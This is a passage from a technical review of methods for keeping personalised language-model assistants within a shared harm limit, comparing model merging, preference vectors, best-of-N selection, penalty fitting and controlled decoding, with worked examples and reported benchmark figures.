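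| Weights (helpful, harmless, humorous) | Random choice | MOD | Averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.42 | 1.31 |
| One third each | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.22 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | −0.28 | −0.26 | −0.55 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | −0.71 | −0.84 | −0.92 |

In seven of the ten weightings, the averaged model was less harmless than a random choice, though sometimes by very little. That contradicts the first hypothesis for harmlessness, the quantity a harm limit depends on. MOD fell below the random choice only once, at the highest weight on helpfulness, but the averaged model was often more helpful than MOD. At weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, for instance, the averaged model scored 1.34 for helpfulness and MOD scored 0.99.

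These 2024 results come from models that are now old, and none of the three models had to meet a harm limit. More recent studies have used newer models and more ways of merging.

#### Preference vectors

Liang, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, add up changes in parameters instead of averaging models. For each quality they train two models with direct preference optimization, one on people's choices and one on the same choices reversed. Subtracting the second model's parameters from the first's gives a *preference vector*, which represents a shift toward that quality. The final model is

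θ = θ_base + η_helpful × φ_helpful + η_harmless × φ_harmless

where θ_base holds the starting model's parameters, each φ is a preference vector and each η is a number that a user can change within seconds. The table compares the result on Llama 3.1 8B, with both values of η at 1, with two alternatives. The learned score comes from a harm model with its sign reversed.

| Method | Harmlessness, learned score | Harmlessness, rated by GPT-4o | Refusals of harmless questions |
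|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soup | 5.57 | 8.60 | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 5.44 | 8.44 | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors | 3.25 | 8.04 | 10.1% |

The soup was as harmless as the model trained under a constraint, so interpolating weights doesn't always make a model less safe. Both were also more likely to refuse harmless questions than the model built with preference vectors, which was somewhat less harmless. In a small human evaluation, people ranked the preference-vector model's answers well ahead of the other two models' for helpfulness and slightly behind them for harmlessness.

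Adding vectors for more qualities lowered the learned harmlessness score. With Llama 3.2 3B, the score was 3.59 with vectors for helpfulness and harmlessness. Adding a vector for emotional support lowered it to 2.91, adding one for honesty lowered it to 3.37, and adding both lowered it to 2.67. A developer with a limit of −3 on the average harm score (a harmlessness score of at least 3) would have met it with two vectors and broken it with four. The harmlessness vector kept its full weight throughout, so the loss came from interference between the vectors.

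The numbers η also give users direct control over safety. Liang and colleagues varied them from −1 to 1 and found that both qualities changed smoothly. Such control is useful for tone or length, but for harmlessness, a value below zero pushes the model toward harmful answers.

#### Comparing many merging methods

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared thirteen ways of merging model parameters. For each of two base models, they trained five models on different mixes of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness data, then merged the five. The table gives scores on Salad-Bench, a safety test where higher scores mean safer models.

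| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.2 | 78.1 |
| Trained for harmlessness alone | 92.4 | 85.4 |
| Average of the five models' scores | 91.1 | 80.6 |
| Rewarded soup | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Range of all thirteen merges | 88.0–92.2 | 80.1–84.4 |

The soups scored close to the average of the five models, as a random choice would. No merge on either base was as safe as the model trained for harmlessness alone, so every merge would break a limit set at the safest model's score. A limit that all five models met would mostly have held on Mistral, where even the lowest-scoring merge was above the least safe of the five, at 74.8. On Llama, the least safe model scored 89.8, and three of the thirteen merges scored below it.

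Merging with a less safe model has a more predictable effect. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged instruction-trained models with the raw models they came from, to recover more realistic levels of confidence. Toxic output increased with the weight on the raw model, but no mixture was less safe than the raw model. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) merged 120 models and found that, on well-aligned base models, the share of harmful requests answered rose steadily with the weight of an uncensored model, while the merging method hardly mattered.

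#### When one model's changes drown out another's

Even two models trained for safety may not mix well. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B to grade how harmful medical requests are on a four-level scale, and another to refuse jailbreak prompts. They then merged the two at equal weights using four common methods.

| Model | Correct harm grades | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless requests answered |
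|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to grade harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Four merged models | 0.6–12.9% | 81.1–85.3% | 72.9–81.0% |

After merging, refusal survived almost intact and the ability to grade harm nearly disappeared. The two sets of parameter changes were almost perpendicular, not opposed. But the refusal training used about 29 times as much data, and its changes were four to five times as large in every layer. The merging methods that keep the largest changes favored refusal most.

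Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test with equal amounts of data. With three of the four methods, the mixed model still got at most 10.5% of harm grades correct. With the fourth, it got 20% correct, below the 25% expected from guessing, and refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. Unequal data was therefore only part of the cause. The experiment covers a single pair of tasks on a very small model, so larger models may do better.

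This matters for personal rewards because models merged with equal weights can have unequal influence. A model trained on a user with extreme preferences may have changed much more than the model trained to limit harm, and an equal-weight average of the two would then mostly reflect the user's preferences. Rescaling both sets of changes to the same size before merging might help, but Choudhary and colleagues leave that test to future work.

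#### Layer scaling

Some methods reduce interference by treating a network's layers differently. Wang, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *LiNeS*, observed that the early layers hold knowledge shared across tasks, while the later layers hold most of what training on a specific task adds. Their method multiplies the changes that training made to each layer by a factor that grows steadily from the first layer to the last. For soups of LLaMA-2 7B models trained for two qualities of summaries, it gave better trade-offs than plain averaging at every weighting.

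The rewards in that test measured general quality and faithfulness to the source, so the effect on harmlessness is unknown. In the soup experiment, the factor rose from 1 in the first layer to 2 in the last, so the method enlarged the changes as well as rebalancing them. This enlargement could strengthen refusals or a dangerous preference, depending on which the later layers had learned.

#### Testing the mixture itself

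No one appears to have published an experiment that trains several models to the same harm limit and then tests whether their mixtures stay within it. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, recommends separate safety tests for merged models, including attempts to provoke harmful answers, because combining parameters can create weaknesses that the original models didn't have.

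Testing every mixture is a lot of work if users choose their own weights. If weights change in steps of 10%, three models have 66 possible weightings and six models have 3,003. A developer can reduce this number by offering a short list of tested mixtures. The tests should focus on mixtures of models trained for very different tastes, which carry the greatest risk under multiplication, and on mixtures with the least weight on harmlessness. If the system chose between models at random, the developer would need to test only the three or six originals.

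## Applying the harm limit during text generation

A developer who doesn't want to test thousands of mixtures can use a single model without changing its parameters. The model generates several candidate answers, or several ways to continue an unfinished one, and the system uses the personal reward and the shared harm model to choose among them. The developer can change the harm limit by changing the selection rule, without retraining the model. Each request takes more computation, because the system generates and scores text that the user never sees.

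### Choosing among finished answers

The simplest method is *best-of-N selection*. The system samples N complete answers from the reference model, scores them and returns the one with the highest score. With a harm penalty, the score is r_u − λc, as in training. The outcome differs from training, though, because the system always takes the top answer, however small its lead, instead of drawing answers with probabilities that depend on their scores.

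Suppose the system samples four answers to the wedding question, each equally likely to recommend the crash diet or the moderate plan. Ana prefers the diet by only 0.5 points, and an assistant trained without a penalty would recommend it 62% of the time. Best-of-four recommends the diet whenever at least one of the four answers does, which happens 94% of the time. The table gives the harm rate under different selection rules.

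| Selection rule | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Highest personal reward | 94% | 94% |
| Highest r_u − λc, with λ = 1 | 6% | 94% |
| Highest r_u − λc, with λ = 4 | 6% | 6% |
| Safe answers first, then highest personal reward | 6% | 6% |
| The same, with a refusal if no candidate is safe | 0% | 0% |

With four candidates, there is a 6% chance that all of them recommend the diet. With 20, that chance drops to one in a million, and the chance that at least one doesn't recommend it rises from 94% to almost 100%. The penalty doesn't change which response is chosen until λ reaches a threshold, which is 0.25 for Ana and 3 for Ben. A user with a reward gap of 20 would still get the diet at λ = 4.

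Best-of-N limits how much any reward can change the assistant's answers, because it only chooses among answers the reference model writes. If the reference model recommends the diet 1% of the time, Ben gets that recommendation at most 18% of the time with 20 candidates. Training on his reward at β = 1 would raise the rate to 80%. Sampling more weakens this protection, and with 100 candidates, Ben's rate could reach 63%.

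Ranking harm first removes any trade-off between harm and the user's reward. The system drops every candidate with a harm score above zero, then picks the remaining one the user would like most. It needs a prepared refusal for when no candidate passes. If a jailbreak prompt makes the reference model answer harmfully 90% of the time, for example, all 20 candidates are harmful in 12% of cases. Ben's reward will also still select any harmful answers that the harm model wrongly passes.

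Always returning the candidate with the lowest harm score would favor refusals over useful answers that are also safe. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* (2026) gives evidence for using a threshold instead. The researchers sampled 20 responses per prompt from a reasoning model and scored their safety with Llama Guard 3. The share of safe responses rose sharply as the score approached the threshold and leveled off at about 90% beyond it. Requiring a higher score would therefore have done little to reduce the remaining 10% of unsafe responses.

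*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) generalizes the same idea. Its method maximizes one objective during generation and requires the others only to reach set thresholds. To enforce a shared harm limit this way, the developer would have to set the harm threshold and let the user set only the other thresholds.

### Fitting the penalty without training

If a developer prefers a penalty, λ has to come from somewhere. Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA), which Chittepu and colleagues proposed in 2026, calculates it from a limit on average harm. It uses the same function of λ as one-shot alignment but skips the training that follows. The developer samples 20 answers to each of 2,000 prompts, scores them all for reward and harm, and then searches for λ:

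1. Choose the λ in the middle of the search range.
2. Weight each stored answer by exp((r − λc)/β), and compute the weighted average of the harm scores.
3. If the average is above the limit, continue in the upper half of the range. Otherwise continue in the lower half.

For Ben, with a harm limit of −0.9, β = 1 and a search range from 0 to 10, the search tries λ values of 5, 2.5, 3.75 and 4.375. These give average harm scores of −0.96, 0.46, −0.64 and −0.88, and the search converges on 4.47. The search works because average harm can only fall as λ rises. Each step is arithmetic on stored scores, so Chittepu and colleagues could repeat the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts in about two minutes. They used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values, which errs toward a stricter penalty. The search runs once, before anyone uses the system, and every request uses the same λ.

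#### Whole answers and single tokens

The whole-answer version generates 20 answers and picks the one that scores highest with the fitted λ. Chittepu and colleagues treat this best-of-20 selection as the solution to the constrained problem, but it is only an approximation, because the ideal policy draws answers at random according to their weights instead of always taking the top one. If Ben's limit allowed the crash diet 60% of the time, the search would give λ = 2.8, and best-of-20 would recommend it almost every time. With a 5% limit, best-of-20 would almost never recommend the diet.

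Such jumps partly cancel out across many prompts with different scores. In a test with Llama-3.2-3B, average harm was 0.02 to 0.14 below the limit wherever a penalty was needed. Chittepu and colleagues also advise sampling at least as many answers per request as during the search, because the fitted λ is too strict for a smaller set.

The token-by-token version steers the text as the model writes it. At each step, the system takes the 50 most probable next tokens and adds 2 × (r − λc) to each one's log-probability, where r and c score the text up to and including that token. Even with a perfect λ, this method would not meet the limit exactly, because the correct probability of a token depends on every way the answer could continue, and there are too many to compute. Chittepu and colleagues therefore offer no guarantee for this version.

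#### Results against trained models

The experiments compared both versions with trained models, using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B as base models. The harm limit was −4 for Llama, which gave λ = 0.6, and 0.8 for Qwen, which gave λ = 2.0. Separate reward and harm models from the Safe RLHF project scored the answers to 1,024 test prompts from a public safety data set.

With Llama, best-of-20 had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model unchanged. Its answers were more helpful than those of a model trained with SafeDPO and about as harmless. A model trained with Safe RLHF did better than both. Without a penalty, best-of-20 produced very harmful answers. Raising λ from 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and added little safety. All the token-by-token versions were less helpful than the starting model, though more harmless.

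GPT-4o-mini ranked the methods in roughly the same order, but its ratings of best-of-20 hardly changed with λ. Chittepu and colleagues explain that GPT-4o-mini tends to merge helpfulness and harmlessness, since its ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned scores. That is plausible, but the penalty may also have changed the learned harm score more than it changed anything a reader would notice. The study has no human ratings to settle the question.

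The limits are hard to interpret because the harm score has no fixed zero, as in the high-confidence test, and Chittepu and colleagues chose each limit to suit the starting model's score. A developer whose model meets a limit of −4 can't tell from that how many of its answers are harmful.

### A multiplier for each user

LARA's experiments used one reward for everybody. As with any pooled multiplier, applying a single λ to many personal rewards would let users with strong preferences exceed the limit and give cautious users vaguer answers. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate makes the vagueness worse. Ana prefers a frank answer to a cautious one by 2 points, and the frank answer's harm score is 0.8 higher, so the frank answer wins only if λ is below 2.5. With her own λ of 1.72, she gets a frank answer whenever one of the candidates is frank, but with Ben's λ of 4.47, she gets one only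 if no candidate is cautious.

Searching for a user's λ takes about a hundredth of a second (10,000 searches take two minutes), so most of the computation for a new user is rescoring the stored answers with that user's reward model.

A personal λ adds no compute to a request, since the system samples the same number of answers and scores each one once for reward and once for harm. The sampling itself takes a lot of compute. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) timed a 2-billion-parameter model on one processor in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*. Ordinary generation took 0.32 seconds per 100 tokens and best-of-16 took 1.0 seconds. The time only triples because the processor generates the answers in parallel, but it still has to produce 16 times as much text.

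The developer could fit λ separately for each request, using that request's candidates, which would turn the limit on overall average harm into a limit for each prompt. But this requires a harm score for every candidate, and with those scores the system can simply discard the harmful ones. This kind of veto is hard to achieve through training, but during generation it takes no more computation than a penalty and needs no search for λ. A fitted λ is still useful for weighing small differences in harm among the remaining candidates.

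### Learning a preference from a few questions

These methods assume that the developer already has a reward model for each user. UserAlign, introduced in *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025), does not need one. It generates a pool of 20 answers to the user's question, or 40 images, and asks the user to choose between pairs of them.

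UserAlign describes each answer by a list of numbers, such as how spicy a recipe is and how much plant protein it contains. It looks for the weight the user gives each number by asking them to choose between pairs of answers. Each choice rules out all weights that would have predicted the opposite choice. The next pair consists of the current favorite and the answer that could beat it by the most under the remaining weights. UserAlign stops asking when no answer could beat the favorite by more than a set margin. It needs few questions because it treats every choice as free of error.

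Pădurean and colleagues tested the method with 960 people recruited online, measuring how often they preferred the final answer to the model's default. On food questions, people choosing by their own taste preferred the final answer 79.2% of the time after five comparisons and 85.8% after ten. When the comparisons used random pairs, the rates were 73.3% and 76.7%, and when the answer was picked at random, the rate was 43.8%. For images, the method did only slightly better than random pairs after 20 comparisons, at 82.4% against 79.2%.

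UserAlign has no harm model or harm limit. It only looks for the answer the user likes best, and Pădurean and colleagues mention safeguards only as something a real deployment would need. If the pool held just the crash diet and the moderate plan, UserAlign would choose between them after one question. Ben would pick the crash diet 99.8% of the time and Ana 62% of the time, but UserAlign would treat their choices as equally conclusive.

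A veto would be easy to add because the pool is fixed before the questions start, and the developer should apply it then. If the system removed harmful answers only at the end, users would already have read the crash diet while comparing answers, and the system would have used some of its few questions on options it could never return.

### When other objectives can outvote harm

Several other methods combine more than two scores during generation. Whether they can enforce a harm limit depends on how they combine them.

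#### Helping the worst-served objective

Robust multi-objective decoding, a method by Son and colleagues, favors whichever objective is doing worst instead of using fixed weights. It builds the answer in blocks of 16 tokens. At each step the model proposes 16 possible blocks, and a separate network predicts how the finished answer would score on each objective. The system then looks for the weights that make the highest weighted score among the blocks as low as possible, and picks the block that scores highest under those weights.

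Son and colleagues show that all objectives with a positive weight end up with equal expected scores. An objective that scores above them gets zero weight. Harmlessness is therefore protected only while it is among the objectives with the lowest expected scores, and a personal reward can outweigh it.

Ben's case shows how arbitrary this can be. Let the two objectives be his personal reward and harmlessness, −c. If his rewards are 3 for the crash diet and −3 for the moderate plan, the rule recommends each half the time, where both objectives average zero. Subtracting 7 from both rewards changes none of his predicted choices, because Bradley-Terry predictions depend only on the difference between rewards. But his reward is now the lower of the two objectives whatever the system recommends, so it gets all the weight, and with β = 1 the system recommends the crash diet 99.8% of the time. Adding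 7 instead gives harmlessness all the weight, and the rate falls to 12%.

The method improved safety in the experiments, which used fixed, impersonal rewards. On a data set with five objectives, equal weights lowered safety while improving the others, and the new rule raised it. On a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, GPT-4o compared the lower of each answer's two scores with the lower score of the plain model's answer. The new rule won 59.1% of the time and equal weights 57.6%, a difference that could be chance with about 1,000 prompts. The method took 3.28 seconds to generate 100 tokens, about ten times as long as ordinary generation. Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the method's answers, which won 57.9% of the time and ran at ordinary speed.

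#### Subtracting harm and adding preferences

In its stated design, *ProSocialAlign* ranks harm first, but its equations implement something softer. Before generation, the developer trains a copy of the model on harmful answers, finds the parameters that changed most, and moves the original model's parameters in the opposite direction. This step edits the model's weights once. During generation, the probability of each next token is proportional to

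(corrected model's probability) × (reward model's probability)^(1/β)

The reward model takes a list of weights for empathy, sensitivity, a non-judgmental tone, truthfulness and helpfulness. Neither the correction factor nor the reward factor is ever exactly zero, so no continuation is strictly forbidden, and the reward can restore one that the correction suppressed. Suppose the correction cuts a harmful continuation to 1%, and the reward model favors it over the safe one by ten to one. With 1/β = 2, that preference is squared, and the harmful continuation's probability returns to about 50%. This is unlikely with the reward model in the paper, which learned from pairs of answers meant to be safe, but would be more likely with a reward fitted to Ben's choices.

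On a new benchmark of 1,400 sensitive prompts, the method scored 0.829 for matching the requested weights with Llama 3 8B, against 0.693 for describing the weights in the prompt. In a comparison of three methods on 100 prompts, human annotators preferred its answers 87% of the time. With Llama 3, no harmful requests succeeded against either the full method or a variant that used the reward model without the harm correction. Attacks succeeded more often with Mistral 7B, where the full method had the lowest attack success rate. The weights came from annotators' choices for each category of question, so the experiments didn't test individual users.

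#### A tournament between continuations

*Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament to choose how to continue an answer. A small model proposes seven continuations. Three add-ons to the main model score each one for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and the system rescales each set of scores to the same spread before taking a weighted sum. It then compares the continuations in pairs and draws a winner at random, with better odds for those that did well.

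The rescaling corrects for differences in scale between scores. Without it, the honesty add-on would have had 8.9% of the influence instead of a third, and a combined score for quality, safety and honesty fell from 0.741 to 0.524. Rescaling would help a personal reward with an unusual scale in the same way.

But rescaling also removes the distinction between safe and harmful. Karmakar and colleagues require that adding a constant to every candidate's score leave the ranking unchanged, so their method treats seven harmful continuations the same as seven safe ones whose scores differ by the same amounts. A harmful continuation can also be chosen despite its harm score, because that score's weight can be zero and the final draw is random.

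In the main test, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the combined score was 0.797 against 0.750 for the model alone, but safety fell from 0.975 to 0.964. Changing the weights had little effect on safety, which was 0.955 with all the weight on helpfulness and 0.973 with all of it on harmlessness, so the model's earlier training probably supplied most of the protection. The system wrote 2.13 tokens per second instead of 24.5, so a 300-token answer would take more than two minutes. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the random draw allows some mildly harmful continuations. They suggest excluding these with a harm threshold before the draw, which would add a veto that their ranking rule can't provide.

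### Judging an unfinished answer

One weakness of applying the threshold to continuations instead of whole answers is that the system has to judge harm before the text is complete. For example, "Some people stop eating for five days before a wedding" could lead to a warning or to instructions.

The three token-by-token methods that Chittepu and colleagues tested with LARA differ in how they score unfinished text. ARGS uses a model trained only on complete answers. PARGS trains on unfinished text but gives each fragment the label of the whole answer, so a harmless opening sentence counts as worse because a dangerous diet followed it. CD-Q predicts the finished answer's likely score. It gave the best results of the three, and its answers became steadily less harmful as λ rose.

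Such predictions have another problem when the reward is personal. Son and colleagues, for example, define the predicted score by assuming that the reference model will write the rest of the answer. Suppose the reference model would finish the sentence about fasting with harmful advice 10% of the time. The expected harm score is −0.8, so the sentence passes a limit of 0. But Ben's reward will influence the rest of the answer, and at β = 1 it raises the chance of harmful advice to 98%. The system can still intervene at later steps, but Ben's reward can outweigh a harm penalty at each of them, and a veto helps only while the model can still propose a safe way to continue.

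Judging larger pieces of text makes the predictions easier but leaves fewer chances to intervene. In one of Son and colleagues' tests, blocks of 16 and 32 tokens worked best, and they suspect that shorter blocks were too hard to tell apart.

*On Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (2025) treats writing an answer as a sequence of decisions under a safety constraint and proves that a system can stay safe with probability approaching one. For harm models that can only score complete answers, the method trains a small network to predict the final harm from the language model's internal state. In practice, the protection depends on how accurate that network is, including on the kinds of answers that an unusual personal reward produces.

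A developer can also run the harm model on the finished answer to avoid relying on predictions alone. This takes only one extra score per answer, but the assistant then can't display any text until the check is done. Otherwise, Ben may read the crash diet before the check rejects it.
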